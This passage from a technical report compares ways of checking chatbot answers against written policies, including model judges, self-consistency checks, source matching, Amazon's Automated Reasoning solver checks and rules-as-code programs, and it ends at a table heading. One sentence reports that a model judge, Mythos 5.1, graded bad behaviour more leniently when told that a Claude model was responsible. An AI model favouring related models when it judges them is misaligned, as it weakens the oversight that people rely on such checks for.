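Suppose the chatbot tells the lamp's buyer: "You can return it, because it is unused and arrived within the last 21 days. We'll refund you in 3 working days." A checker of this kind would find that the customer's message supports the claims about the lamp's condition and delivery, that rule 3 contradicts the claim that the customer can return it, and that nothing in the policy supports the promise of a refund in 3 working days. Checking each claim separately prevents one invented detail from being overlooked in an otherwise accurate paragraph. Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, found that a small detector called HHEM had trouble with such local errors when it judged whole summaries, and that checking shorter segments helped.

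Splitting works less well for rules than for plain facts, because a rule's meaning is often spread over several clauses. "You may take leave if you give 8 weeks' notice" is right under the invented leave policy above. If the splitter produces "you may take leave" as a separate claim, the checker may reject a right answer. A checker that compares each claim only with the most similar passage may also approve the lamp refund based on rule 1.

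General models are now better than most of the dedicated detectors at recognizing when an answer departs from a supplied text. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds on seven datasets containing faithful and unfaithful answers or summaries. The scores below are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognizing faithful and unfaithful answers.

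| Checker | Average of seven datasets | FinanceBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 57.6 | 40.9 | 73.7 |
| MiniCheck (7-billion-parameter version) | 68.5 | 50.4 | 53.1 |
| Lynx | 77.3 | 74.3 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.4 | 60.8 | 62.6 |
| o4-mini | 82.6 | 88.9 | 71.9 |

FinanceBench is the most informative column for policy questions, because its answers often require calculation as well as lookup. HHEM and MiniCheck did about as well on it as random guessing, while o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, did very well. Turning on written reasoning in the small model Qwen3-4B raised its FinanceBench score from 56.7 to 83.0. The general models in the table date from 2025, so current ones presumably do better.

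The dedicated detectors are still fast and cheap to run. Zhang and colleagues' evaluation took 10 minutes with HHEM, compared with 8 hours for an older method that checks answers in several stages. HHEM also had the best RAGTruth score in the table, so a detector can be a sensible choice if it has done well on the kind of text an organization uses.

### Judging the whole answer

The simplest method is to give a capable model the document, the question and the full answer, and ask whether the document supports everything in the answer. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in 2024, works this way with documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Three models from different developers act as judges, and the benchmark averages their scores. The judges first reject answers that don't properly address the request, so a model can't score well with a true but useless answer. They then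 check whether the document supports the remaining answers.

Răduță and colleagues call retrieval plus a model judge the mainstream pattern of 2026. The system retrieves passages, drafts an answer and has the judge score it. If the score is too low, the system searches again or declines to answer. Some judges still split the answer into claims before scoring it, but they can do this within one prompt.

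A judge can also explain its verdict and suggest a correction, though less reliably. When Liu and colleagues asked o4-mini to detect, locate and correct errors in one pass, it recognized 89% of faulty summaries but scored only 41 out of 100 for locating the faulty sentences. Running the three tasks as separate steps raised the location score to 79, but it required more calls to the model and lowered detection to 82%.

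### Comparing repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), can check answers without a document to compare them with. It asks the model the same question several times and compares the replies. The replies should agree if the model learned the fact in training, and they tend to differ if it didn't.

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version in their 2026 paper. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they weren't, the system declined to answer. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracy and net scores.

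| Model | Right, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For three of the models, the check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers and far fewer of the right ones. It still lowers accuracy, so it scores worse under the usual grading.

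The method is less promising for policy questions. The answers to SimpleQA questions are names and dates, so two guesses will rarely match. Many policy questions have a yes-or-no answer, so two wrong answers always agree. A model that misreads rule 3 may also well misread it every time.

### A test of simple source matching

Răduță and colleagues also tested a check that uses no language model. It takes values such as amounts and dates from an answer, looks for exact or near matches in the source, checks whether related figures add up, and combines the results into one score. They expected it to catch invented details that are stated confidently and that a model judge might rate as plausible.

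They ran it on RAGTruth, a collection of real answers by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral and Llama 2 to requests that came with a source text. Human annotators marked every passage that conflicted with the source or had no basis in it, and an answer with any marked passage counted as hallucinated. The researchers used 15,090 answers to choose the cut-off score, then applied it unchanged to 2,700 others, split equally among question answering, summaries and descriptions of structured records.

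About 65% of those 2,700 answers were clean. The check flagged 84% of the hallucinated ones, but only 41.5% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. These figures imply that it approved roughly 790 answers, about 150 of which were hallucinated. In the terms used above, its soundness rate was about 94%, its precision 81% and its recall only 36%. It was most useful on structured records. On question answering, four out of five answers it flagged were clean.

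Two small model judges did much better on the same answers. The table uses AUROC, the chance that a checker rates a random hallucinated answer as riskier than a random clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Checker | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exact matching only | 0.627 |
| Exact and near matching, plus arithmetic | 0.640 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.846 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 0.843 |
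| Matching averaged with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.841 |
| Matching averaged with GPT-5.4-mini | 0.837 |

Averaging the matching score with a judge's score worked slightly worse than using the judge's score alone. Răduță and colleagues think a better way of combining the two, such as declining to answer whenever either check fails, might still help. Their result is more credible because it reflects badly on a product their employer sells. But the answers come from models that are now several generations old, and newer models' errors may be subtler.

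Matching works poorly for rules. It would catch a chatbot that says "30 days" when the policy's limit is 21, but it would pass "yes, you are within 21 days" for the half-price lamp because "21 days" appears in the text.

### What an organization gains

A model judge works on any text, including rules with terms like "reasonable notice" that are difficult to define in logic. It needs no policy model, so nobody has to translate the handbook into logic or check the translation. When the leave policy changes, the organization replaces the document and the judge uses the new version from the next question on. These advantages may be enough for a small employer with a ten-page handbook to choose a model judge.

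The organization also benefits from other people's research, because it can replace the judge with a better model in an afternoon. It should rerun its tests first, since a new model can be worse in one respect and better in others, as Mythos 5.1 shows.

### When the author and the judge make the same mistake

The main objection is that a language model is a poor check on another language model. Răduță and colleagues argue that a judge has the same bias towards plausible text as the model that wrote the answer, and that both may accept a falsehood if the search returns a convincing but wrong passage. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that model judges favour longer answers even when they contain errors, and often accept fluent falsehoods. Judges may also favour models like themselves. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour more leniently when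 told that a Claude model was responsible, but only by 0.1 points out of 10.

Supporters reply that an organization can use judges from different developers and let them vote. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make mistakes on the same answers. Suppose each judge passes 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. In the middle column below, all their mistakes are independent. In the last column, every judge passes the same 3% of wrong answers, and their other mistakes are independent.

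| Judges | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers passed, independent mistakes | Wrong answers passed, some shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Two, both must approve | 19% | 0.25% | 3.0% |
| Three, majority decides | 2.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% |

Three votes greatly improve both measures at low cost if the judges' mistakes are independent. When judges share some mistakes, adding more of them soon stops reducing the rate of false approvals, so a tenth judge would be a waste of money.

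Real judges are probably somewhere in between, depending on the question. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, they got three different made-up answers, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy", so comparing the replies would have exposed the problem. Mistakes about rules are less likely to differ, because models that learned from similar text may all overlook the same unusual term. The RAGTruth scores don't show how much judges' mistakes overlap, because two judges can have nearly equal AUROC whether they miss the same answers or different ones.

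Adding judges doesn't help if they are all given the same incomplete passage. Ten models given only rule 1 will all approve the refund for the half-price lamp. Giving the judge the whole policy, or letting it run its own search, would probably help more than adding another judge.

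## The case for testing each answer with a logic solver

A second language model can judge whether an answer is correct, but its verdict may change if it is run again. If an employee disputes an answer about leave a year after receiving it, the employer can produce the explanation the second model wrote but can't show that this explanation determined the verdict. Supporters of solvers want the last step, from the rules and the employee's facts to the answer, to be a calculation that anyone can repeat.

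A solver gives the same verdict every time it receives the same rules, facts and claim, provided it finishes. It can also list the rules the verdict depends on. For a long policy, that might be four out of several hundred, few enough for a person to compare with the original document. Bayless and colleagues, who describe Amazon's version of such a checker, point out that someone else could recheck the result from this list alone with a different theorem prover, so a regulator wouldn't have to trust Amazon's solver.

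Solvers also remain just as accurate when conditions are nested more deeply, though they may become slower. The language models in Liu, Wang and colleagues' experiment became less accurate as nesting deepened.

Byron Cook, the Amazon vice-president whose team develops these tools, goes further in an interview with Werner Vogels (2026), *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems*. Cook thinks lack of trust often stops companies from deploying AI systems, and that "the only way to deliver that much-needed trust is through neurosymbolic AI", meaning neural networks combined with tools such as solvers. That claim is too strong for low-stakes questions, such as when a hotel serves breakfast, and Cook accepts that the need depends on the stakes. Cook also concedes that translation into logic is hard to get right, that groups struggle to agree on what their own rules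 mean, and that scaling will always be a challenge for solvers.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

In December 2024, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, previewed Automated Reasoning checks as part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards that customers can add to a language model. AWS wrote in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) that such tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy". It announced the general release in August 2025 in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). The 99% figure needs closer examination, which follows below.

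Bayless and colleagues posted their paper on the system in November 2025 and have since revised it. The following account relies mainly on the revised version and AWS's documentation. Almost all public information about the design comes from AWS, which sells the system.

The service works in two stages. The first turns a policy document into a policy model and runs only when the policy is new or has changed. The second runs every time the chatbot gives an answer that the company wants to check.

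### Building the policy model

Software first splits the document into short passages, because language models reason less reliably about long texts full of irrelevant detail. A language model then goes through each passage, picks out the statements that it can express in logic, and writes variables and rules for them. It writes these in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers that puts the operator first. The first line of the invented leave policy might become

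`(=> (and (>= serviceMonths 12) (>= noticeWeeks 8)) leaveAllowed)`

where `=>` means "if … then". If the model writes something malformed, such as a rule with a missing bracket, the software sends the faulty line back with the error message and asks for a repair. This catches only broken syntax. A rule that says 6 weeks instead of 8 is perfectly good SMT-LIB.

Next, the software combines the results from all the passages. Different passages often produce different names for the same idea. For example, one passage of a handbook might have produced *serviceMonths* and another *monthsEmployed*. If both remain, an employee's "14 months" may be stored in one variable while the leave rule uses the other, and the solver can't connect them. The software therefore computes an embedding for each variable, as a retrieval system does for each passage, and merges variables whose embeddings are similar.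 It also renames variables that share a name but not a meaning, such as *notice* for leave and *notice* for resignation. Finally, it deletes duplicate rules. Embeddings only estimate meaning, so the software can merge variables that should stay separate or miss real duplicates.

Each variable also has a plain-English description, which the second stage uses to interpret what people write. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions "the single most important factor in translation accuracy". If the description of *serviceMonths* doesn't explain how to convert years to months, an employee's "two years" may not be converted to 24 months, or may not be assigned to the variable at all.

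Bayless and colleagues treat the result as a first draft that may contain errors and omissions. Vetting is optional, but the service provides several tools for it. A linter, a program that looks for suspicious patterns, reports unused variables, rules that contradict each other and sets of rules unconnected to the rest. People can also read the rules in SMT-LIB or structured English. Fixed templates produce the English, so no language model can introduce a mistake at that point. A reviewer who finds an error can describe it in plain language and have a language model repair the rule.

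Reviewers can check a short policy by reading every rule, but when Bayless and colleagues ran the first stage on a 274-page document, it produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. Few reviewers would read all of those attentively, so testing is more practical at that size. A reviewer can write a question, an answer and the verdict they expect, much as a programmer writes tests for code. If the actual verdict is different, the error may be in the policy model or in the translation of the test.

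Tests that the solver generates don't have that ambiguity, because no language model has to translate the scenario, so any error must be in the policy model. The solver looks for a combination of values that the policy model allows, and the reviewer says whether such a case could occur. For the leave policy, the solver might generate a case in which an employee with 14 months' service who gave 3 weeks' notice may take leave. This would expose the gap described earlier, and the reviewer could add a rule to close it.

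*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which translates policies into a different logical language, Datalog, names the two properties a reviewer needs to establish. *Coverage* means that every relevant requirement in the document appears in the formal version. *Faithfulness* means that every formal rule has a requirement in the document that justifies it. AWS now automatically scores two similar properties in a "fidelity report", which also links each rule to its source sentences. The links are probably more useful than the scores, because a reviewer who knows the policy but no logic can check them one by one.

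### What the logic can't express

The rules have to fit a fragment of logic called QF_NIRA, which stands for quantifier-free non-linear integer and real arithmetic. Each variable is true or false, a whole number, a real number, or one of a fixed list of values, such as types of leave. Rules can combine variables with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", compare them, and do arithmetic. "Non-linear" means a rule can multiply one variable by another, for example a discount rate by a price.

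"Quantifier-free" means that rules can't use "for every" or "there is some". A rule about one employee's leave is allowed, because the variables describe whichever employee is asking. "No two managers in a team may be on leave in the same week" isn't, because it applies to every pair of managers. Someone could write out all six pairs for a team with four managers, but not for a team of unknown size. Bayless and colleagues accept this restriction because organizations write their policies for people to read, and such texts rarely need complex quantification. That seems right for refund and benefits policies, but less so for staff rosters.

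The fragment has no built-in way to express that one event follows another, so it is poorly suited to the step-by-step procedures that Pham and colleagues handle with model checking. It also can't inspect free text, so AWS advises customers to use ordinary code to check, for example, whether a password meets a set of requirements. A phrase like "reasonable notice" can be encoded only if someone chooses a number of weeks or turns "reasonable" into a true-or-false variable. If it becomes a variable, a language model has to judge what is reasonable during translation, and the solver doesn't check that judgement.

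Some rules can be written in the supported fragment of logic but are still too hard to check. No program can prove or disprove every statement in non-linear integer arithmetic, and AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that exponents or irrational numbers may cause a timeout.

### Translating the question and the answer

In the second stage, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises, P, and a conclusion, C. Suppose an employee writes, "I've been here 14 months and I'm giving 10 weeks' notice. Can I take parental leave?" and the chatbot says yes. The translation should be

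- P: *serviceMonths* = 14 and *noticeWeeks* = 10
- C: *leaveAllowed* is true

An answer with several claims produces several such pairs. Premises usually come from the question, but they can also come from the answer. For example, the answer "Yes, if you give 8 weeks' notice" adds the premise *noticeWeeks* ≥ 8.

A solver then compares the translations. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes the standard test, which is to search for values that make one formula true and the other false. If no such values exist, the formulas are equivalent. Comparing the text isn't enough, because "*serviceMonths* ≥ 12" and "not *serviceMonths* < 12" look different but mean the same thing.

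Amazon's service turns this kind of comparison into a confidence score. The score for a pair (P, C) is the share of the three translations that support it, where a translation T supports the pair if

> T ⊨ (P ⇒ C) and T ⊭ ¬P

The symbol ⊨ means "entails" (what is on its right follows from what is on its left), ⊭ means "does not entail", and ¬ means "not". The second condition excludes translations that rule out P, because "if P then C" would then be true whatever C was.

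If all three models produce equivalent pairs, the score is 1. If two conclude that the employee may take leave and the third concludes the opposite, the service returns two pairs, scored 2/3 and 1/3. By default it accepts only pairs that all three translations support, though the operator can lower this threshold.

The service compares the translations before the solver applies the policy's rules, which makes the comparison strict. Suppose the employee had written "two months' notice", and one model translated this as 8 weeks and the others as 9. Both are long enough for leave, but the translations differ, so the service reports an ambiguity and doesn't approve the answer. LINC, an earlier research system, gets a verdict from a solver for each translation and takes a majority vote. It would approve the answer in this case, but it would also count two different misreadings as agreement if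 they led to the same verdict.

### The verdicts

For each pair that passes the threshold, the solver adds the policy model, M, and returns one of four verdicts. In the table, ∧ means "and".

| Verdict | Condition | Example from the leave policy | What the operator gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | "I've been here 14 months, so less than a year. Can I take leave?" | Any rules that conflict with the premises or each other |
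| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | 7 months' service; answer "yes" | The rules that the answer contradicts |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | 14 months' service, 10 weeks' notice; answer "yes" | The rules that support the answer |
| Satisfiable | M ∧ P ⊭ C and M ∧ P ⊭ ¬C | 14 months' service, notice unknown; answer "yes" | One scenario in which the answer is true and one in which it is false |

The service tests the conditions in the order shown. It has to test for Impossible first because premises that contradict the policy entail both C and its opposite. Without that test, it would label every answer based on such premises Invalid.

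An Impossible verdict can also expose a fault in the policy model. Suppose the first stage turned rule 1 of the shop's refund policy into "if the item is unused and arrived within 21 days, refund", and turned the separate section on sale items into "if the item was reduced and isn't faulty, no refund". These rules give opposite results for the working, half-price lamp that arrived 5 days ago, so any answer about it is Impossible. The shop needs to add "and was full price" to the first rule. Bayless and colleagues repeatedly found this kind of conflict when they vetted an airline's refund policy.

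Sometimes the service can't reach any of the four verdicts. *TranslationAmbiguous* means the confidence score was too low. The operator sees two competing readings and a scenario that fits only one of them, and these often show which variable description needs work. *NoTranslations* means the models found no variables for some or all of the text, as they would if someone asked the leave chatbot about the weather. *TooComplex* means the text or its translation was too large to process.

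An answer with several claims receives the worst result given to any of them, so one doubtful claim is enough to prevent approval of a long answer. AWS ranks the results, from worst to best, as ambiguous, Impossible, Invalid, Satisfiable and Valid.

The service only returns its findings, and the company's own software has to act on them. AWS recommends sending a Valid answer to the user and rewriting or blocking an Invalid one. For a Satisfiable answer, it suggests adding the missing condition, asking the user about it, or sending the answer with a caveat. A check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, according to Bayless and colleagues. It also needs the complete answer, so a chatbot that normally shows its reply word by word would have to make the user wait.

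### The park-admission example

Bayless and colleagues illustrate all this with an invented park that has the following prices:

- Admission is $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but anyone who gets a discount pays a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can use credits, worth $1 each, for up to half of the admission fee. Credits cost $0.60 each and come in lots of five. Anyone who uses them gets a discount of at most 25%.
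- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a visit in the low season. The chatbot answers that it isn't.

Without credits, the chatbot is right. The low-season price is $37.50, the discount reduces it to $22.50, and the processing fee brings it to $32.50. With tax, the visit costs $35.75, which is 35 cents too much.

With credits, the discount falls to 25%, so the fee is $28.125 plus $10, or $38.125. Half of that is about $19.06, so the senior can use up to 15 credits. Fifteen credits cost $9 and cover $15 of the fee, which leaves $23.125 to pay in cash and brings the total to $32.125 before tax. Bayless and colleagues apply the tax to this total, which gives about $35.34, so the senior can get in with 6 cents left over.

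| Credits | Fee before tax | Cost of credits | Cash | Total with tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $32.50 | $0 | $32.50 | $35.75 |
| 5 | $38.125 | $3 | $33.125 | $39.74 |
| 10 | $38.125 | $6 | $28.125 | $37.54 |
| 15 | $38.125 | $9 | $23.125 | $35.34 |

Only the last row fits the budget. Each credit saves 40 cents, so 15 credits save $6, more than the $5.625 the visitor loses through the smaller discount.

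The service translated the question into three premises: the visitor is a senior, it is the low season, and the visitor has $35.40. The conclusion was that the park doesn't allow entry. All three translations agreed. The solver returned Satisfiable and gave two scenarios. The visitor buys 15 credits and gets in in the first, and buys none and can't get in in the second. The paper gives the admission fee before tax in the first scenario and after tax in the second. This may be a presentation error, and it doesn't affect the verdict, since the visitor without credits can't afford the fee either way.

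Bayless and colleagues also gave the policy, the question and the answer to Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 and asked them to judge the answer. Both calculated the $35.75 correctly and accepted "not enough". Their responses mentioned the credits but didn't calculate the price of the visit with them. Opus's stated reason was that a 25% discount is worse than a 40% one, so credits must make the visit more expensive. Sonnet gave the same reason and added that the credits themselves cost money. Neither compared the smaller discount with the saving on each credit, which is the failure to compare alternatives described earlier.

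This is a single example, chosen by the people who built the system, and both judges are much less capable than today's models, which would probably do the extra sums. It is therefore weak evidence of how often judges fail. But it does show why a solver wouldn't make this particular mistake, since a solver can't return Valid if any permitted purchase makes the answer false.

The verdict on the chatbot's answer is Satisfiable, not Invalid, even though a visitor would probably call the answer wrong. This is because the policy model treats the number of credits as an unknown fact, like an employee's notice period, although the visitor chooses it. "Can I visit?" means "Is there some number of credits that makes the visit affordable?", and the logic cannot express "there is some". A plain "yes" would therefore also be Satisfiable. "Yes, if you buy 15 credits" should be Valid, and it is the most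 helpful of the three answers.

### What a Valid verdict proves

A Valid verdict means the solver has proved that the translated conclusion follows from the translated rules and premises (M ∧ P ⊨ C). This is narrower than the definition in AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckValidFinding*, a reference page for programmers, according to which the claims are "definitively true and logically implied by the premises". AWS's guide to the concepts has a more careful description, in which the translation step may contain errors and the verdict is correct if the translation is. Three models can also agree on the same misreading. The main question for critics is whether such mistakes undermine the whole approach.

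The solver's verdict is repeatable only if the translation stays the same. The language models translate afresh each time, so the same question and answer could be Valid today and ambiguous tomorrow. But a company can keep a record of each check, containing the translation, the supporting rules and the version of the policy model. Anyone can run a solver on that record years later and get the same verdict. If an employee disputes an answer about leave, that record is much better evidence than a judge's explanation, because both sides can see exactly which rule or fact they disagree about.

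The proof also doesn't show that the premises are true. Suppose an employee mentions 14 months' service but says nothing about notice, and the chatbot replies, "Since you've given 10 weeks' notice, you can take leave." The translation would presumably include the 10 weeks as a premise, and the conclusion would follow from it, even though the chatbot made up the figure. An employer could catch this with a separate check, comparing the premises with its personnel records or with what the employee wrote.

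A Valid verdict may not cover the whole answer either. For the earlier answer "Yes, on full pay", a policy model built from the leave policy would have no variable for pay, so the service could find "yes" Valid and list "on full pay" separately as untranslated text. In AWS's example, a student claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note, and the claim might be Valid if no variable records whether a note is fake. AWS tells customers to treat untranslated text as a warning sign. A company whose software looks only for the word "Valid" would send the promise of full pay to the employee.

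Finally, the proof applies only to the wording that the models translated. If the chatbot later shortens the answer or makes it friendlier, the new wording is unchecked. Cutting "if you give 8 weeks' notice", for example, turns a Valid answer into one with an omitted condition. The service supports only US English, so an employer with Spanish-speaking staff would have to check an English draft and then translate it, and those employees would read an unchecked translation. Any company that uses such a check should make it the last step or repeat it after every change.

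### Other designs from 2026

Several systems from 2026 try to improve the translation. Amrollahi and colleagues have a model turn each formal rule back into English and then formalize that English again, and a solver compares the two formal versions. They tried this on 227 rules from two Texas legal codes. Rules that failed the comparison had drifted in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed, according to a separate measure. Passing doesn't guarantee a correct translation, since both formal versions can contain the same error. Hou, Erata and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a large one's translations (*Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, 2026). Its median time was 4 seconds, compared with 17 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. But on a test of general logical reasoning, its first attempt was right only 44% of the time, up from 16% before training,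 so it would still need cross-checking.

Other papers use logic to check the model's reasoning or the information it has, rather than its final answer. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) formalizes each step of a model's written reasoning, which can reveal when a right answer was reached for bad reasons. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), who work on damage reports for medical devices, use logic to test whether the model has enough information before it writes anything. Afterwards, they compare dates and serial numbers exactly and free text by similarity of meaning.

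A larger group of systems checks what an AI agent does, which matters when a chatbot can issue refunds as well as promise them. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests each proposed action against formal rules and takes the facts from trusted records, which reduces the risk from invented premises. *Soteria* (2026) verifies a whole plan in advance, including the order of its steps. It would reject a plan to cancel a flight booking without first confirming that the customer hasn't flown. Yu (2026), in *NOMOS*, compiles a written policy into a fixed program that needs neither a solver nor a language model when the agent acts. In simulated airline customer service, this cut the share of record-changing actions that broke the encoded rules from 66% to 3%. The compiler first had to repair or discard 37% of the rules that a model had extracted. Faisal (2026), in *AWS re:Invent*, reports that AWS's new Greenlight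 service, in preview since 1 December, keeps agents within limits that a company writes in plain language.

In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) use the language model only to extract the facts from the customer's question. The solver then works out the answer itself, instead of checking one the model drafted. They use answer set programming, a form of logic in which a rule holds by default until an exception overrides it. The shop's refund, for example, would apply unless something showed that the lamp was a sale item. If the customer doesn't mention the price, the program assumes that the normal rule applies, whereas Amazon's service would report Satisfiable. This approach yields more answers but risks assuming something false.

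## The case for computing the answer from rules written as code

Supporters of rules as code want more systems to work like the design by Nair and colleagues, which computes the answer instead of checking a draft. People write the rules as a program in advance, and the language model only collects the facts from the conversation and puts the program's result into words.

### How a computed answer differs from a checked one

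The shop's refund policy needs only a few lines of code:

- if the item is faulty and arrived within the last 12 months, give a refund
- if the item is unused, was full price and arrived within the last 21 days, give a refund
- otherwise, give no refund

Suppose a customer writes, "My half-price lamp came five days ago and I haven't used it. Can I return it?" The system could answer in four steps:

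1. The language model fills in a form with fixed fields: 5 days since delivery, not used, reduced price, and "unknown" for whether the lamp is faulty.
2. The program tries both values for the unknown field. A faulty lamp qualifies for a refund and a working one doesn't, so the chatbot has to ask. If the lamp had arrived two years ago, the answer would be "no" either way and the chatbot could skip the question.
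3. The customer replies that the lamp works. The program returns "no refund" and gives the exclusion of sale items as the reason.
4. The language model, or a fixed template, turns this into a sentence.

With a checker, the language model would first have drafted an answer, perhaps "yes, you are within 21 days". After the solver rejected it, the software would have needed a better draft or a person to take over. A program can also search for the best option, which Amazon's checker can't do. For the park described earlier, a program could try every permitted number of credits and tell the visitor to buy 15.

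The main drawback is that a program can answer only the questions its writers anticipated, so a customer who asks whether another branch accepts returns will get no answer.

The last step can also spoil a correct result. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a hackathon project that generated emergency alerts with a small language model, Apertus 8B. When the model only filled slots in a text that code had built, the hazard's official name and all the facts appeared word for word in 99% of 120 alerts, compared with 45% when it translated freely. For refunds, a template is probably safer, even if it sounds a little stiff.

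### From the British Nationality Act to Logic-LM

Researchers turned statutes into programs long before language models existed. In 1986, Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act 1981 in Prolog, a language in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for a proof. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) present their company's rules engine as a successor to that work. Prolog normally treats anything it can't prove as false. This suits a policy that ends "the shop gives no other refunds", but it is risky when a customer has forgotten to mention a relevant fact.

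Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko introduced Catala, a programming language for legislation, in 2021. It lets programmers write a general rule and its exceptions separately, as in statutes. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, notes that a Catala version of France's family benefits matched the official simulator and revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another project that encodes benefit rules.

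Governments have taken up the idea under the name Rules as Code, which the OECD defines as an official version of rules that computers can process. Simpson and colleagues mention government-backed programmes in New Zealand, France and Germany.

Three research systems from 2023 gave the translation to language models. LINC turns the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic and passes them to a theorem prover. Logic-LM does something similar, but has the model correct its translation when the solver reports an error. In SatLM, the model writes the problem as a set of constraints and a solver works out the answer. All three translate the whole problem each time, including the rules. That saves people from writing code, but it means no one has vetted the translated rules before they are used.

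### The tax study

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, a study first posted in August 2025, compared both approaches with direct answers. They used SARA, a test set based on nine sections of the US federal tax code, which its makers had edited to remove ambiguity. It includes 100 invented cases that ask how much tax someone owes, and an answer counts as right only if it is correct to the nearest dollar. The researchers tried three methods:

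- *Direct answer.* The model reads the statutes and the case and works out the tax itself.
- *Full translation.* The model writes a Prolog program containing both the rules and the facts. If the program doesn't run properly within 10 seconds, the system declines to answer.
- *Hand-made rules.* People have already written the statutes in Prolog. The model translates only the facts, and sees correct translations of five similar cases.

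They also tested a refusal rule, under which the system answers only if two separate runs agree.

To weigh wrong answers against refusals, they put a price on each outcome:

- If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the amount overstated.
- If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 and by more than 10% of the true amount, the cost is a penalty of 20% of the shortfall.
- If it declines, the cost is $270, the average American's cost of filing a tax return.
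- Anything else costs nothing.

The average cost per case is what a service would have to charge to break even if it paid for its own mistakes. A service that always declined would have to charge $270 per case. Each cell in the table gives the number of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, then the average cost.

| Model | Direct answer | Full translation | Hand-made rules | Hand-made rules, two runs agree |
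|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0, $533 | 39 / 31 / 30, $229 | 87 / 8 / 5, $248 | 81 / 5 / 14, $40 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0, $6,432 | 75 / 15 / 10, $47 | 81 / 13 / 6, $60 | 74 / 8 / 18, $58 |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0, $299 | 53 / 13 / 34, $123 | 86 / 9 / 5, $16 | 84 / 6 / 10, $29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0, $304 | 38 / 10 / 52, $250 | 40 / 16 / 44, $379 | 20 / 3 / 77, $215 |

Hand-made rules helped all three OpenAI models, especially GPT-4.1. Full translation was less accurate. GPT-5 got 53 cases right this way, compared with 76 when it answered directly. Full translation still cost less than half as much as direct answers, because many of its failures were programs that didn't run. Each of those costs $270, while a wrong tax bill can cost thousands. o3's 44 wrong direct answers cost an average of about $14,600 each.

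How much the refusal rule saved depended on which errors it removed. For GPT-4.1 with hand-made rules, it cut wrong answers only from 8 to 5, but their cost fell from about $234 per case to about $2, presumably because the rule removed one or two very expensive mistakes. GPT-5's wrong answers already cost only about $2 per case, so the rule added refusals and saved nothing. In its discussion, the paper attributes the lowest cost, $15.78, to the refusal rule, but its results give that figure for a single run and $29.28 with the rule.

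A refusal rule can also work without a solver. When DeepSeek-R1 answered directly twice and the system accepted only matching answers, the cost fell from $304 to $94, the lowest for that model. DeepSeek-R1 did much worse with hand-made rules, mainly because it often failed to produce a program that ran. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that training in long written reasoning may make a model worse at the simpler task of copying facts into a fixed format.

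These costs are rough, since a single large error among 100 cases can change the average a lot. The formula is also lenient towards understatement, and assigns no cost to telling someone who owes $8,000 that they owe $4,000. SARA's right answers come from the same handwritten Prolog that the third method uses, so a system with that code can't misread the law. The increase from 48 to 87 right answers is therefore what an organization might gain if its code is already correct, and it leaves out the cost of making the code correct.

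### Writing a new program for each question

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested the version without hand-made rules on a wider range of questions. The benchmark, released in April 2026, has 6,232 tasks on federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. The researchers tested eight general-purpose models on 251 of the hard tasks. Each model either answered directly, wrote a Prolog program containing the rules and the facts, or wrote such a program after seeing examples.

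The table gives GPT-5.1's scores. For tax amounts and baggage fees, the score is the percentage of right answers. The others have only two possible answers and are scored by macro F1, where guessing gets about 50 if the two answers are equally common. The last column counts the models that did better with a program than without, using the better of each model's two program scores.

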